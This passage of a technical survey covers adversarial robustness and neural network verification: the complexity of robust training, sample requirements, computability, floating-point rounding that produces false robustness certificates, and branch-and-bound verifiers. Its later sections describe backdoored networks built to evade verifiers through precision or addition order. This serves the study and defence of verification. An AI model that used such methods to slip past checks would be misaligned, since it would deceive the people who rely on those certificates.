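It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. The preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites a 2025 conference paper on this subject, *Oblivious defense in ML models*, by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues. A classical trick for correcting faulty programs shows how this can work.

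Suppose each input is a string of bits, and its correct label is "odd" or "even" depending on the number of ones in certain positions. The buyer knows this rule but not which positions matter. The supplied model is right on 99% of random strings but may be wrong on any string that contains a trigger. To classify a string x, the buyer draws a random string r and makes a string y by flipping each bit of x where r has a one. The correct label of x is "odd" exactly when the correct labels of r and y differ, so the buyer runs the model on r and y and never on x.

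Whatever trigger x contains, r and y are each completely random on their own, so the model labels both correctly at least 98% of the time. If the buyer repeats this 25 times and takes the majority answer, the chance of an error is below one in a trillion for every x. Any backdoor stops working, though the buyer never learns whether there was one. But the method depends on knowing a simple rule relating the correct labels of different inputs, and nobody knows such a rule for photographs.

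## Can training find a robust classifier when one exists?

Training can fail to find a robust classifier even where one exists. On some constructed tasks, an accurate classifier is easy to learn and there is enough data to learn a robust one, but doing so would take a large family of learning algorithms exponential time. Choosing a network's weights so that it is robust at even one input is also harder, in the worst case, than attacking a finished network. These results all rely on specially built tasks or networks, and none covers natural data such as photographs.

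### Some weights, for every input

Training a classifier to be robust at an input x requires solving a problem of the form "are there weights such that, for every x′ in the perturbation set, the classifier gives x′ the same label as x?" Problems in Σ2P have this form. Marro and Lombardi prove that this one is Σ2P-complete for ReLU networks with fixed-precision inputs, for every ℓp norm, whereas attacking a trained network of this kind is only NP-complete. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no training algorithm could solve every instance in polynomial time, even with a verifier that answered instantly.

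The problem also needs a rule about which weights the trainer may choose. Otherwise, the trainer could set every weight in the last layer to 0. The network would then give all inputs the same label and be robust everywhere. Marro and Lombardi therefore include a validity condition, which can be any test of the weights that runs in polynomial time. It could require a minimum accuracy on a list of labelled examples, for instance. (Their printed formula says that validity "implies" robustness, which would let any invalid weights count as a solution, but the proof requires both.)

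The proof starts from a logical formula whose variables fall into two groups. Those in the first group become weights, which the validity condition restricts to 0 or 1. Those in the second become input coordinates, which count as true above 0.5. Every coordinate of the original input is 0.5, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.5. The network always gives the original input the label 0, and it gives any other input the label 1 exactly when the formula is true. The weights are therefore robust exactly when they make the formula false for all values of the input variables.

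The formula from the first section can serve as an example:

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D).

If A, B and C are weights and D is the only input, the trainer can set all three weights to false. The first bracket is then false for every D, so the network is robust. If only B and C are weights, all four settings of B and C have adversarial examples. For example, if B is true and C is false, an attacker can make the formula true by setting D to true.

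### Does this explain the failed defences?

Marro and Lombardi consider the theorem a reasonable explanation for the long record of broken defences, even though it covers only the worst case. They note that, in practice, formulas that mix "there is" and "for every" are much harder for logic solvers than formulas with "there is" alone.

One reason to doubt this explanation is that ordinary training is also very hard in the worst case. For example, training networks with sigmoid units is as hard as deciding whether equations and inequalities involving exponentials have a real solution, yet developers trained such networks successfully for decades. Worst-case hardness alone is therefore not enough to conclude that training will fail.

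The hard instances also depend on the validity condition. In these instances, nearly all of the network is fixed, and the trainer controls only a few switches. A trainer who could choose the whole network could make it robust at nearly every image in the benchmark training sets without any search. As shown earlier, the classes in these sets are far enough apart that the network only has to give each input the label of the nearest training image. ReLU units can compute ℓ∞ distances and their minimum exactly, and the network's size grows roughly in proportion to the number of images times the number of pixel values in each. Such a network would label new photographs poorly, so the practical difficulty is being accurate and robust on images outside the training set, which the theorem doesn't address.

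Finally, the theorem covers only defences that work by choosing weights. Several of the broken defences that Marro and Lombardi list, including MagNet and the detectors, instead inspect or alter each input when the classifier is in use. Marro and Lombardi argue that such defences can avoid the asymmetry, so the theorem can't explain why these failed.

### Checking each input as it arrives

Their own defence, Counter-Attack, works this way. It refuses to answer if an exact attack finds an adversarial example within ε of the input, so an attacker must move an input farther than ε to fool it. This reverses the asymmetry, because the attacker's problem is now the Σ2P-complete one.

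The protection is stronger for inputs that the system accepts. If it accepted x and x′ with different labels and they were at most 2ε apart, their midpoint would be within ε of both and would need both labels. An attacker who starts from an accepted input must therefore move it more than 2ε, apart from rounding. A check in one norm also gives some protection in another. An ℓ∞ check at radius ε stops ℓ2 attacks up to ε, and an ℓ2 check at ε stops ℓ∞ attacks up to ε/√n, where n is the number of coordinates.

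The defender must do extra computation on every input. Since attacking any polynomial-time classifier is in NP, a classifier that is Σ2P-hard to attack must take more than polynomial time to run, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Marro and Lombardi's experiments with exact distances took slightly more than one core-hour per image and network. That figure includes heuristic attacks and test runs, and checking a single radius takes less work than finding the exact distance, but the networks were very small.

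Checks that need less computation give only part of the guarantee. A heuristic attack may let the system accept inputs that aren't robust, while a sound but incomplete verifier makes it reject some that are. Either way, the rejection rate depends on the underlying network. If no input were robust at radius ε, the system would reject every input, so Counter-Attack complements robust training but can't replace it.

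### How much data does robustness need?

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why known learning methods produce vulnerable classifiers:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Finding one takes too much training data.
3. The data are sufficient, but finding one takes too much computation.
4. Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

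They argue against the second and show that the third is possible.

Their argument about data is a counting argument. Suppose that one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate classifiers is perfectly robust, and the learner has 70,000 examples from each of two classes. A candidate with a robust error above 1% on either class has a probability of at most 0.99⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ of being robust at every example. The probability that any such candidate is robust at every example is below one in 10,000, even with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates. A candidate that is robust at every example therefore almost certainly has a robust error of at most 1% on each class. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but trying 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates one at a time is impossible.

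The argument extends to infinite families of tasks that a finite number of cases can approximate. If a neural network with m weights and ℓ layers can generate something close to the data for each class, the required number of examples grows in proportion to mℓ, up to logarithmic factors. This assumes that a robust classifier exists, and the learned classifier may be slightly less robust than that one.

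Robustness can still require more data than ordinary accuracy. Bubeck and colleagues describe a task from Schmidt and colleagues in which the two classes are well-separated bell curves in d dimensions. One example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning one that resists ℓ∞ changes of constant size takes on the order of √d examples. By the counting argument, on the order of d examples are always enough for this task.

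A more general guarantee uses the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of classifiers is by the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds on a line, which label everything below some number 1 and everything else 0, have VC dimension 1. They can give a single point either label, but given two points, no threshold labels the larger one 1 and the smaller one 0. *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner, 2024) cites a 2019 theorem by Montasser and colleagues that every class with finite VC dimension is robustly learnable for any choice of perturbation sets, including infinite ones. The theorem covers ReLU networks of a fixed size, because they have finite VC dimension.

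This guarantee is for improper learners, which may return a classifier from outside the class, such as a vote among several members. It also bounds only the number of examples needed, not the amount of computation. A shortage of data is therefore not a fundamental obstacle for these classes, but the learner may still be far too slow to use.

### Enough data but no efficient learner

To show that the third explanation is possible, Bubeck and colleagues build a task in which most input directions contain only bell-curve noise. In a few hidden directions, the two classes take different values, but their averages look like those of the noise.

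A simplified version has one hidden direction. Along it, inputs from the first class take the values −1 and 1 with equal probability. Inputs from the second take the value 0 with probability 2/3, and −1.73 and 1.73 with probability 1/6 each. Both classes have mean 0, variance 1 and an average cube of 0, as a standard bell curve does, but values from different classes are always at least 0.73 apart. With 100 hidden directions like this, inputs from different classes are at least 7.3 apart in ℓ2 distance, so anyone who knows the directions can classify robustly. The actual construction matches more moments (averages of higher powers) and blurs the values slightly.

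The theorem concerns statistical-query algorithms, which learn from averages of chosen functions over each class, accurate to within a stated error, rather than from individual examples. Many standard learning methods fit this model, including stochastic gradient descent and logistic regression. A function's average differs detectably between the classes only if the function is closely aligned with the hidden directions. There are exponentially many nearly perpendicular choices for these directions, and each query can rule out only a tiny share of them.

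With the construction so far, even an ordinary classifier is hard to learn. Bubeck and colleagues therefore add one coordinate that is 0 for the first class and a small number ρ for the second. An efficient algorithm can then learn a linear classifier that predicts the label from this coordinate. An attacker who may move inputs by more than ρ can erase the difference, so a robust learner must still find the hidden directions.

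The resulting task has a classifier robust to ℓ2 changes of any chosen constant size, and on the order of d examples are enough to identify one. But a statistical-query algorithm needs exponentially many queries to find a classifier robust to changes only slightly larger than ρ, even if the answers to its queries are exponentially precise.

This lower bound doesn't rely on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP, but it covers only statistical-query algorithms, which exclude nearest-neighbour methods, for example. Bubeck and colleagues believe the task is hard for every efficient algorithm, though they can't prove it. They note that the only known problems that are exponentially hard for statistical queries but easy for other algorithms involve linear equations over finite fields. They also leave open whether anything similar holds for natural data, partly because there is no agreed mathematical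 definition of natural images.

### Hiding the rule with cryptography

Cryptographic assumptions can extend such results to all efficient algorithms. Marro and Lombardi report that Degwekar and colleagues (2019) described tasks for which learning a classifier with 99% robust accuracy is as hard as Learning Parity with Noise. In this problem, the solver must find a secret set of positions in a bit string. The solver sees random strings, each labeled by whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even, but some of the labels are wrong.

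A simplified task shows how this can separate robust from ordinary learning. Each input contains 1,000 random strings, each with one answer bit, and ends with a bit that gives the class directly. Each answer bit is correct with probability 90% in the first class and 10% in the second.

An ordinary learner can tell the classes apart by reading the last bit, but an attacker can overwrite that bit. A classifier that knows the secret can ignore the last bit and count the correct answers, of which there are about 900 in the first class and 100 in the second. Changing one bit affects at most one of the 1,000 answers, so an attacker who may change 300 bits can't bring the first count much below 600 or the second much above 400, and the classifier is robust. To be robust without knowing the secret, a learner must tell the classes apart from the noisy answers alone. If Learning Parity with Noise is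 hard on random instances, no efficient learner can do this.

Marro and Lombardi describe Learning Parity with Noise as NP-hard. This is true of its worst-case version, but a learning task draws its data at random, so the result needs the stronger assumption that random instances are hard. Cryptographers widely believe this for suitable noise levels, but nobody has proved it.

Both constructions include a fragile signal that is easy to learn and a robust one that is hard to find. Photographs may contain fragile signals too, but people recognise objects in them fairly robustly. We have no comparable reason to think the robust signal in photographs is as hard to find as a cryptographic secret.

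### Learners that must finish

The results so far concern how long learning takes. Gourdeau and colleagues ask whether any algorithm can learn robustly, even with unlimited running time. They require the algorithm to finish on every set of examples and to return a program that also always finishes. They prove that there is a class that such an algorithm can learn without robustness, but that no such algorithm can learn robustly, even though the class is robustly learnable if the learner need not be an algorithm.

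In their simpler example, the inputs are whole numbers. Each classifier in the class gives the label 1 to at most two even numbers and 0 to all other even numbers, and it gives every odd number the same label. An attacker can't change odd numbers, but may change an even number 2i to an odd number 2j + 1 if program i, given i as input, stops within j steps. Running program i for j steps is enough to check whether a particular change is allowed.

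Suppose half of the data are the number 2i with the label 1, and the other half are 2k with the label 0. If program i stops, the attacker can turn 2i into an odd number, so a robust classifier must label odd numbers 1. If program k stops, the classifier must label odd numbers 0. If at most one of the two programs stops, the class contains a perfectly robust classifier. To find it, a proper learner must choose the right label for odd numbers, and no algorithm can do this for every pair of programs.

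An improper learner can avoid the problem on these data by returning a classifier outside the class. This classifier is a program that labels 2j + 1 as 1 if program i stops within j steps and as 0 otherwise. It is robust whichever of the two programs stops.

A second example defeats improper learners as well. Here no classifier is perfectly robust, and the learner must come close to the best one in the class. For each logical formula, the data consist of three numbers:

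| Number | Share of the data | Correct label | What an attacker can change it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1/2 | 1 | Any odd number |
| v | 1/6 | 1 | Nothing |
| w | 1/3 | 0 | v, or any odd number that encodes a proof of the formula |

If the formula has no proof, the best classifier labels v as 0. It is wrong on v but robust on u and w, so its robust error is 1/6. If the formula has a proof, an attacker can change u and w to the same odd number, so no classifier is robust and correct on both. The best choice is then to accept an error on w and label v as 1, which gives a robust error of 1/3. In either case, the wrong label for v would add at least 1/6 to the robust error. The label a good learner gives v would therefore show whether the formula has a proof, which no algorithm can decide for every formula.

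Gourdeau and colleagues show that learning can be possible even when no algorithm can check whether a given classifier is robust and correct at a given example, and that having such an algorithm doesn't guarantee that learning is possible. A learner can do without the check because it may be able to avoid the classifiers that are hard to check. In their example, a smaller class of easily checked classifiers always contains one of the best.

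The counterexample showing that this isn't sufficient uses classifiers numbered by j. Classifier j is robust at a certain point only if a given program stops within about j steps. Checking any one classifier is easy, but if the program never stops, a learner can't tell when to give up looking for a robust one. This example rules out proper learners when the class may contain no perfectly robust classifier. If some classifier in the class is known to be robust at every example in a sample, a learner can always find one by trying the classifiers in order.

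All these constructions need both infinitely many inputs and perturbation sets designed around undecidable problems. If inputs have a fixed number of bits, there are only finitely many possible classifiers, and an algorithm can compare them all. The only possible obstacle for image classifiers with ordinary perturbation sets is therefore computation time.

### Networks too small for their data

*The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) presents two theorems as contributions to the 18th problem on the mathematician Steve Smale's list for the twenty-first century, which concerns the limits of artificial intelligence. The first is that, for certain tasks, every network of a size fixed in advance is either inaccurate or unstable once there are enough data, although some larger network is both accurate and stable.

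The correct label in these tasks depends only on the first coordinate, and it alternates between 0 and 1 in stripes that get narrower as that coordinate approaches 0. In one version, the data points have first coordinates of 0.667, 0.4, 0.286, 0.222 and so on, with labels 0, 1, 0, 1. The second coordinate is 0 for points labelled 0 and a tiny number δ for points labelled 1. A network can get every label right by dividing the second coordinate by δ, but an attacker can then change the network's answer by shifting that coordinate by δ.

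Without that signal, the network must follow the stripes. Along a line, the output of a network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units has at most 101 linear pieces. Each piece can cross a threshold at most once, so the network can follow at most 101 label changes. If the data contain many more, the network must misclassify some of the altered points. Bastounis and colleagues prove that one small perturbation, changing at most two coordinates, causes errors at many of the data points. A larger network with enough pieces can follow all the stripes and ignore the second coordinate.

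They conclude that there is no remedy within standard deep learning, and that adversarial training "will reduce the performance if it increases the stability". This is correct for these tasks and a fixed network size, but the cause is a lack of capacity. No stable and accurate network of the given size exists, so no training method could find one. Developers can choose a larger network when they have more data, and the theorem doesn't show that training would fail then. The theorem is closer to Bubeck and Sellke's law, which says that a smooth fit needs more parameters, than to a limit on training algorithms.

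The constants in the proof are also far from practical. For a network with 100 hidden units, the theorem applies only when there are at least about four billion data points. At that size, the stable network ignores changes to all coordinates except the first, but its guarantee for the first covers only changes smaller than 10⁻⁶⁰. A better proof might improve these numbers, but the guaranteed radius must still shrink as the data grow, because the construction makes the stripes narrower.

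### When the training data are inexact

The second theorem is about computing a network that is known to exist. Training usually looks for a network that nearly minimises a loss, such as the average squared error on the training set. Bastounis and colleagues prove that, for certain collections of training sets, no randomised algorithm can compute the outputs of such a network, even approximately, with a guaranteed probability above 1/2. This holds even though the algorithm only has to give the network's outputs on the training points, and the proof does not rely on local minima.

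The result depends on the algorithm being able to read each coordinate to any finite number of binary digits but never receiving the exact value. In the striped task, suppose the algorithm reads a thousand digits of the second coordinates and finds only zeros. The signal δ may be exactly 0, or it may be nonzero but too small to appear in those digits.

The correct answers in these two cases are far apart. If δ is positive, however small, a network of the given size can fit every label. If δ is 0 and there are enough stripes, every network of that size misses some training label by at least 1/2. The algorithm must answer after reading finitely many digits, and any finite number of zeros is consistent with both cases. Choosing between the two answers by coin flip is correct with probability 1/2 in each case, and no algorithm can guarantee a higher probability.

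This is similar to exact ties in sigmoid networks, where an algorithm can calculate a difference to any precision but never confirm that it is 0. Here too, the difficulty disappears if the algorithm can read the data exactly, as it can with pixel values stored as whole numbers. Bastounis and colleagues argue that inexact input is the more realistic model, because floating-point arithmetic rounds even simple fractions such as 1/3, and rounding errors often have the same effect as a small change in the data. This is a good reason to expect numerical problems when the right answer depends on tiny differences, but it doesn't show that the answers to ordinary training problems do.

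The theorem can also count an algorithm as failing for an error that would hardly matter to a developer. An algorithm that returned the correct labels would be right for every positive δ and would fail only when δ is exactly 0, because no network of the given size can be that accurate.

The theorem concerns fitting labels and doesn't require robustness, so it doesn't show that robust networks are uncomputable. Bastounis and colleagues leave open whether the larger, stable networks from their first theorem nearly minimise some robust training objective and, if so, whether an efficient algorithm could compute them.

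## Does a proof about the mathematical network hold for the running program?

A proof about the mathematical network doesn't automatically hold for the program. Most verifiers analyze a network that computes with real numbers, but the program rounds nearly every intermediate result. Researchers have found false certificates for images at the edge of what a verifier could certify, and have built networks that work on one computer and fail on another. Taking the rounding into account does not make robustness harder to decide in theory, but the tools that do so can handle only very small networks.

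### Rounding and the order of additions

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The common 32-bit format has 24 significant binary digits, so near 100,000,000 it can represent only every eighth whole number. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 therefore leaves it unchanged, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. With 64 bits, both orders give 1. Some AI chips use only 16 or 8 bits, and in Google's 16-bit format, 256 + 1 gives 256.

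A neural network mostly computes long sums, and its mathematical description doesn't fix the order of the additions. The order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of images in a batch. On parallel hardware, it can also change between runs.

The network T, which adds up the three distances between its inputs, shows how this can make a correct proof about the network fail for the running program. Its classifier outputs "spread" when T exceeds 2.5 and "close" otherwise. If each coordinate may move by up to 0.625 from 0.5, the maximum of T is exactly 2.5, so no allowed change alters the output "close". But at the allowed point (1.125, −0.125, 0.114), a 32-bit program that adds the distances in the order of the formula gets about 2.5000002 and outputs "spread". A program that adds the two shorter distances first gets exactly 2.5 and outputs "close".

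The problem disappears at a radius of 0.62, where the true maximum is 2.48 and 32-bit rounding changes T by less than a millionth, whatever the order of operations. A certificate is therefore safe if the original label's lead is larger than any possible rounding error, but a verifier that uses only real-number arithmetic doesn't check this.

### False certificates at the boundary

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes an optimisation problem to a commercial solver. They trained one network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. For each network, they chose 32 images that the verifier had certified, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. They darkened each image until the verifier could only just certify it. They then used the verifier to find the point in the perturbation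 set where the original label's lead was smallest, and tried tiny random changes around that point.

They did this for five ways of computing the network's convolutions, all available in the software library PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an adversarial example that the verifier had ruled out. This happened in 32 of the 64 cases that used the fastest method, which also has the largest rounding errors. These figures don't apply to ordinary test images, because Jia and Rinard had moved every image to the boundary. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images. Its looser bounds kept it from certifying any of the darkened ones, so it avoided these errors.

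In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) attacked ℓ2 certificates for unmodified images. For a linear classifier with weights w and bias b, the exact radius is |w·x + b|/‖w‖, but a computer may round it up. Their attack moves the input towards the boundary by the computed radius, then tries many floating-point inputs near that point.

Rounding also affects the computed length of a perturbation, so they counted successful attacks in two ways. The ordinary count uses the length that standard software computes, which may be slightly too short. The strict count includes an attack only if the perturbation's true length is certain to be within the certified radius.

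| What the attack targeted | Success rate, ordinary count | Success rate, strict count |
|---|---|---|
| Exact radius, random linear classifiers | Up to about 50% | Up to about 5% |
| Exact radius, linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits | Up to 23.24% | Up to 0.16% |
| β-CROWN, a very small network that tells 0 from 1 | 2.6% (53 of 2,078) | Not tested |
| Optimisation-based verifier, ordinary MNIST network | 15.8% (1,531 of 9,671) | Not tested |
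| Randomised smoothing, MNIST | Up to 21.11% | Not tested |

In the β-CROWN and optimisation-based tests, Jin and colleagues first found an adversarial example, then used the verifier to try to certify a radius equal to its distance from the original input. The rates therefore describe certificates whose radius just reaches an adversarial example, and some of the examples may lie slightly outside the radius. For smoothing, they allowed a 0.1% failure probability, which covers only sampling error.

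Jin and colleagues recommend using interval arithmetic, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, and reporting the lower limit of the radius. With this change, their attacks on random linear classifiers never succeeded. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius doesn't work in general, because the error depends on the data and the network. With inputs in the billions, the error in one linear classifier's radius reached about 1,000.

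### Networks built to mislead a verifier

Someone who can choose the weights can cause much larger failures. Jia and Rinard built a network in which one unit is never on in real arithmetic, and CROWN correctly proved this. But rounding in the running program could turn the unit on slightly, enough to change the label. They found adversarial examples for all five PyTorch methods.

In 2021, Zombori and colleagues instead targeted rounding errors inside the verifier. They built a backdoored network that triggers errors in the optimisation solver. When Szász and colleagues later tried this network on several verifiers, three of the eight set-ups that gave a result missed the backdoor, and all three used optimisation.

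Szász and colleagues then showed that a verifier can handle its own rounding correctly and still be wrong about the program. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the sum of 1, 1 and 16,777,216 depends on the order of addition. Adding the two ones first gives exactly 16,777,218, so interval arithmetic in that order returns this number as both the lower and upper bound. A program that starts with the large number gets 16,777,216, because each added 1 is lost to rounding. The interval contains the true sum but not the program's result.

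They used sums like this as detectors in an MNIST network with 98.11% accuracy. A detector adds up constants, and its result depends on the precision or the order of the additions. In the chosen environment, the detector activates a backdoor that changes the network's answers, and accuracy falls to 0.11% without any change to the input. One of these networks worked correctly on a graphics card with batches of ten images but failed on the same card with one image at a time.

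They tested eight verifiers in ten set-ups on 100 images. A set-up passed only if it certified none of them.

| What triggers the backdoor | Test environments where it was active | Verifier set-ups that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit or 64-bit precision | The chosen precision | 10 of 10 |
| Many possible orders of addition | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Fewer orders | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| An order that hides the backdoor from nearly every interval calculation | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

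The last backdoor was never active in these tests, so missing it is less serious than missing the precision backdoor. The verifiers also had no information about where the network would run. The 64-bit verifiers were right that the precision backdoor is inactive in real arithmetic, but their certificates were false for the 32-bit program.

Interval arithmetic is sound for a program if both use the same precision and add numbers in the same order. If the order is unknown or can vary, the verifier must cover the smallest and largest results that any order can give. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding these results is NP-hard, and in 2025 they knew of no verifier that was sound for programs whose order of additions can vary.

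A verifier could avoid this search by using a looser bound that holds for every order. In 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error from adding n numbers is at most about (n − 1) × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their absolute values. The large constants in the detectors make this bound so wide that the verifier could not rule out the backdoor. But errors accumulate from layer to layer, so the bound may also be too wide to certify many networks without a backdoor.

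### Is machine arithmetic harder to reason about?

Quantisation means storing a network's numbers in a format with a limited number of bits. In the preprint *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) study how quantisation affects the complexity of reachability under two kinds of conditions on the inputs and outputs.

| Network | Linear conditions | Conditions on individual bits |
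|---|---|---|
| Fractions as weights, exact arithmetic | NP-complete | Not studied |
| Weights already in the machine's format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Fractions as weights, with the format specified separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard |

Local robustness for an ℓ∞ perturbation set needs only linear conditions. When the weights are already in the machine's format, deciding whether an adversarial example exists is in NP, as it is for any fixed-precision inputs, because the example is a short proof that a checker can test with the machine's own rounding. The problem is still NP-hard because the network that encodes a 3SAT formula needs only numbers such as 0, 1 and 1/2, which even small formats represent exactly.

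PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It includes NP and Σ2P, and specialists believe it is larger than both. Henzinger and colleagues proved the PSPACE-hardness result in 2021. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the hardness to the richer specification language, which can refer to individual bits of the inputs and outputs, and report that others have misread the result as a consequence of quantisation. Their own results show that the precision must also be part of the problem, since even with this language the problem stays NP-complete when the weights are already in the machine's format.

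Precision matters for the same reason as a text-length limit written in binary. A precision of a million bits per number takes only seven decimal digits to specify, so an input can be exponentially longer than the problem's description. Alsmann and colleagues show that polynomial memory is still enough for fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. Their algorithm works through the numbers bit by bit, as in addition by hand, and stores only the carries, some rounding information and the activation pattern. This method doesn't work in so little memory for floating-point numbers, because adding them can require shifting one of them by a huge number of places. Unless the exponent has a fixed width, the best upper bound they give is NEXPTIME.

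The NP result for linear conditions with a separately specified format is less certain than the others, because its short proof relies on a theorem about exact linear programs and doesn't show how rounding affects it.

Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound tools for quantised networks are feasible "without any asymptotic overhead". This is true of the complexity class, but the tools could still need much more computation in practice. Rounding turns each linear piece of a ReLU network into a step function with a vast number of steps, so solving one linear program per activation pattern no longer gives an exact answer.

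### Checking the code itself

Another approach is to treat the network as an ordinary computer program and give its code to a software verifier. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight such verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark of 912 C programs ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each program comes with a property to check, which holds for 450 programs and fails for 462.

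Some of these properties hold for real numbers but not for the code. For example, with real numbers, x/(1 + |x|) never falls as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

With 15 minutes per program, the tools gave a correct answer 11% of the time on average and a wrong one 3% of the time. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but it also reported 121 violations that didn't exist. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. Only PeSCo made the more dangerous mistake of declaring faulty programs safe, which it did ten times.

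Success rates fell quickly with size. The average tool solved 42% of the programs containing a single layer, but at most 10% in any category of complete networks. In the category of networks that encode logical formulas, ESBMC solved only 16 of the 96 programs. Each of those 16 formulas had at most eight variables, so a person could check it by trying at most 256 combinations of true and false.

The 1999 C standard leaves the accuracy of functions such as the exponential to each implementation, so a verifier can't determine exactly what they return. When Manino and colleagues supplied explicit code for these functions, CBMC's wrong answers fell from 121 to 25, but most tools solved fewer programs because they had more code to analyse.

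These results are for the tools' 2024 versions. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 programs but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved 114 with no errors.

### What a certificate must state

Jia and Rinard recommend that sound verifiers state which implementations their results cover. Given the failures above, a certificate for a running program should specify:

- the number format of the inputs, weights and intermediate results, and the rounding rule
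- the order of additions, or a guarantee for every order (in practice, fixing the order may mean naming the processor, the library version, the convolution method and the batch size)
- the code for functions such as the exponential
- whether the perturbation set contains all real points or only those the program can represent, and how to calculate an input's distance from the original
- whether the verifier's bounds allow for its own rounding errors.

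Developers can avoid much of this by using whole numbers. Sums of whole numbers are exact in any order, as long as they don't exceed the largest number the format can hold. If T's inputs are whole numbers of thousandths, for instance, every program gets the same value, and at a radius of 0.625 that value is at most 2,500 thousandths. For larger networks, Jia and Rinard describe a similar approach that restricts weights and unit outputs to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are large enough compared with the rounding error, rounding each result to the nearest allowed value removes the error completely.

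## How far do today's verifiers get?

The best verifiers now solve most competition problems about image classifiers with a few million parameters, and they have proved some properties of a network with 138 million. They use branch and bound, which gives exact answers but may have to check exponentially many cases. Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. The best of these networks are certified robust on about two thirds of CIFAR-10 test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, but they are somewhat less accurate on unperturbed images. Large language models have thousands of times more parameters than any of these networks, and different kinds of properties matter for them.

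### Branch and bound

A relaxation alone often has to answer "unknown". Branch and bound reduces the uncertainty by splitting the problem into cases:

1. Use a relaxation to bound the network's output over the whole region. If the bound rules out a change of label, the region is safe.
2. If it doesn't, run the network at the point where the relaxation is largest. If the label changes there, that point is an adversarial example.
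3. Otherwise, choose a ReLU unit that could be on or off within the region, and split the region into a branch where it is on and a branch where it is off. The unit is linear in each branch, so it no longer needs a relaxation.
4. Repeat from step 1 for each branch, until every branch is safe or an adversarial example appears.

This is sound because the branches together cover the whole region. It is complete for ReLU networks because the linear program is exact once every unit is fixed.

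The network T adds up the three distances between its inputs and has a threshold of 2.5. For inputs between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation first gives a bound of 3, which is above the threshold, so the verifier has to split. The two units that compute each distance depend on the sign of the same difference, so one split settles both.

- The first split is on the sign of x1 − x2. If x1 ≥ x2, the first distance is exactly x1 − x2, but the relaxation still lets the other two distances be 1 each. The bound stays at 3.
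- The next split is on x1 − x3. If x3 ≥ x1, the two settled distances add up to x3 − x2, which is at most 1. The third distance is also at most 1, so the bound is 2 and this branch is safe. If x1 ≥ x3, the bound is still 3.
- The last split, on x2 − x3, is needed only where x1 is the largest. It fixes the full order of the coordinates, and the bound is 2 in both branches.

The half with x1 ≥ x2 therefore ends in three safe branches, and by symmetry so does the other half. The search ends with six final branches, each with a bound of 2, after computing 11 bounds in total.

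If each coordinate may move by 0.65, the same search finds an adversarial example after one split. In the branch with x1 ≥ x2, the relaxation is largest at x1 = 1.15 and x2 = −0.15, whatever x3 is. Running the network there gives T = 2.6.

With k uncertain units, there can be up to 2ᵏ final branches. Suppose a network adds up ten copies of T, each with its own three inputs between 0 and 1, and the threshold is 20.5. The true maximum is 20, but each copy whose input order is not yet fixed can add 3 to the bound instead of 2. Each final branch must therefore fix the order in all ten copies, which takes 6¹⁰ branches, or about 60 million. Checking the copies separately would take only 60 branches, but the basic method doesn't do this. If the threshold were above 30, the first bound would be enough. The number of branches needed therefore depends on how close the true maximum is to the threshold,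 as well as on the number of uncertain units.

Modern verifiers need little computation for each branch. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes how the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, encloses each uncertain unit between straight lines and adjusts their slopes by gradient steps to tighten the final bound. Because it doesn't have to solve a linear program for each branch, a graphics card can process thousands of branches at once. Another tool, NeuralSAT, records combinations of unit states that cannot occur and skips every branch that contains them.

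### The annual competition

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool can claim that the property holds, supply a counterexample (an input that violates it), or answer "unknown". Related problems are grouped into a benchmark, whose time limits should total at most six hours. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and scores 0 for "unknown".

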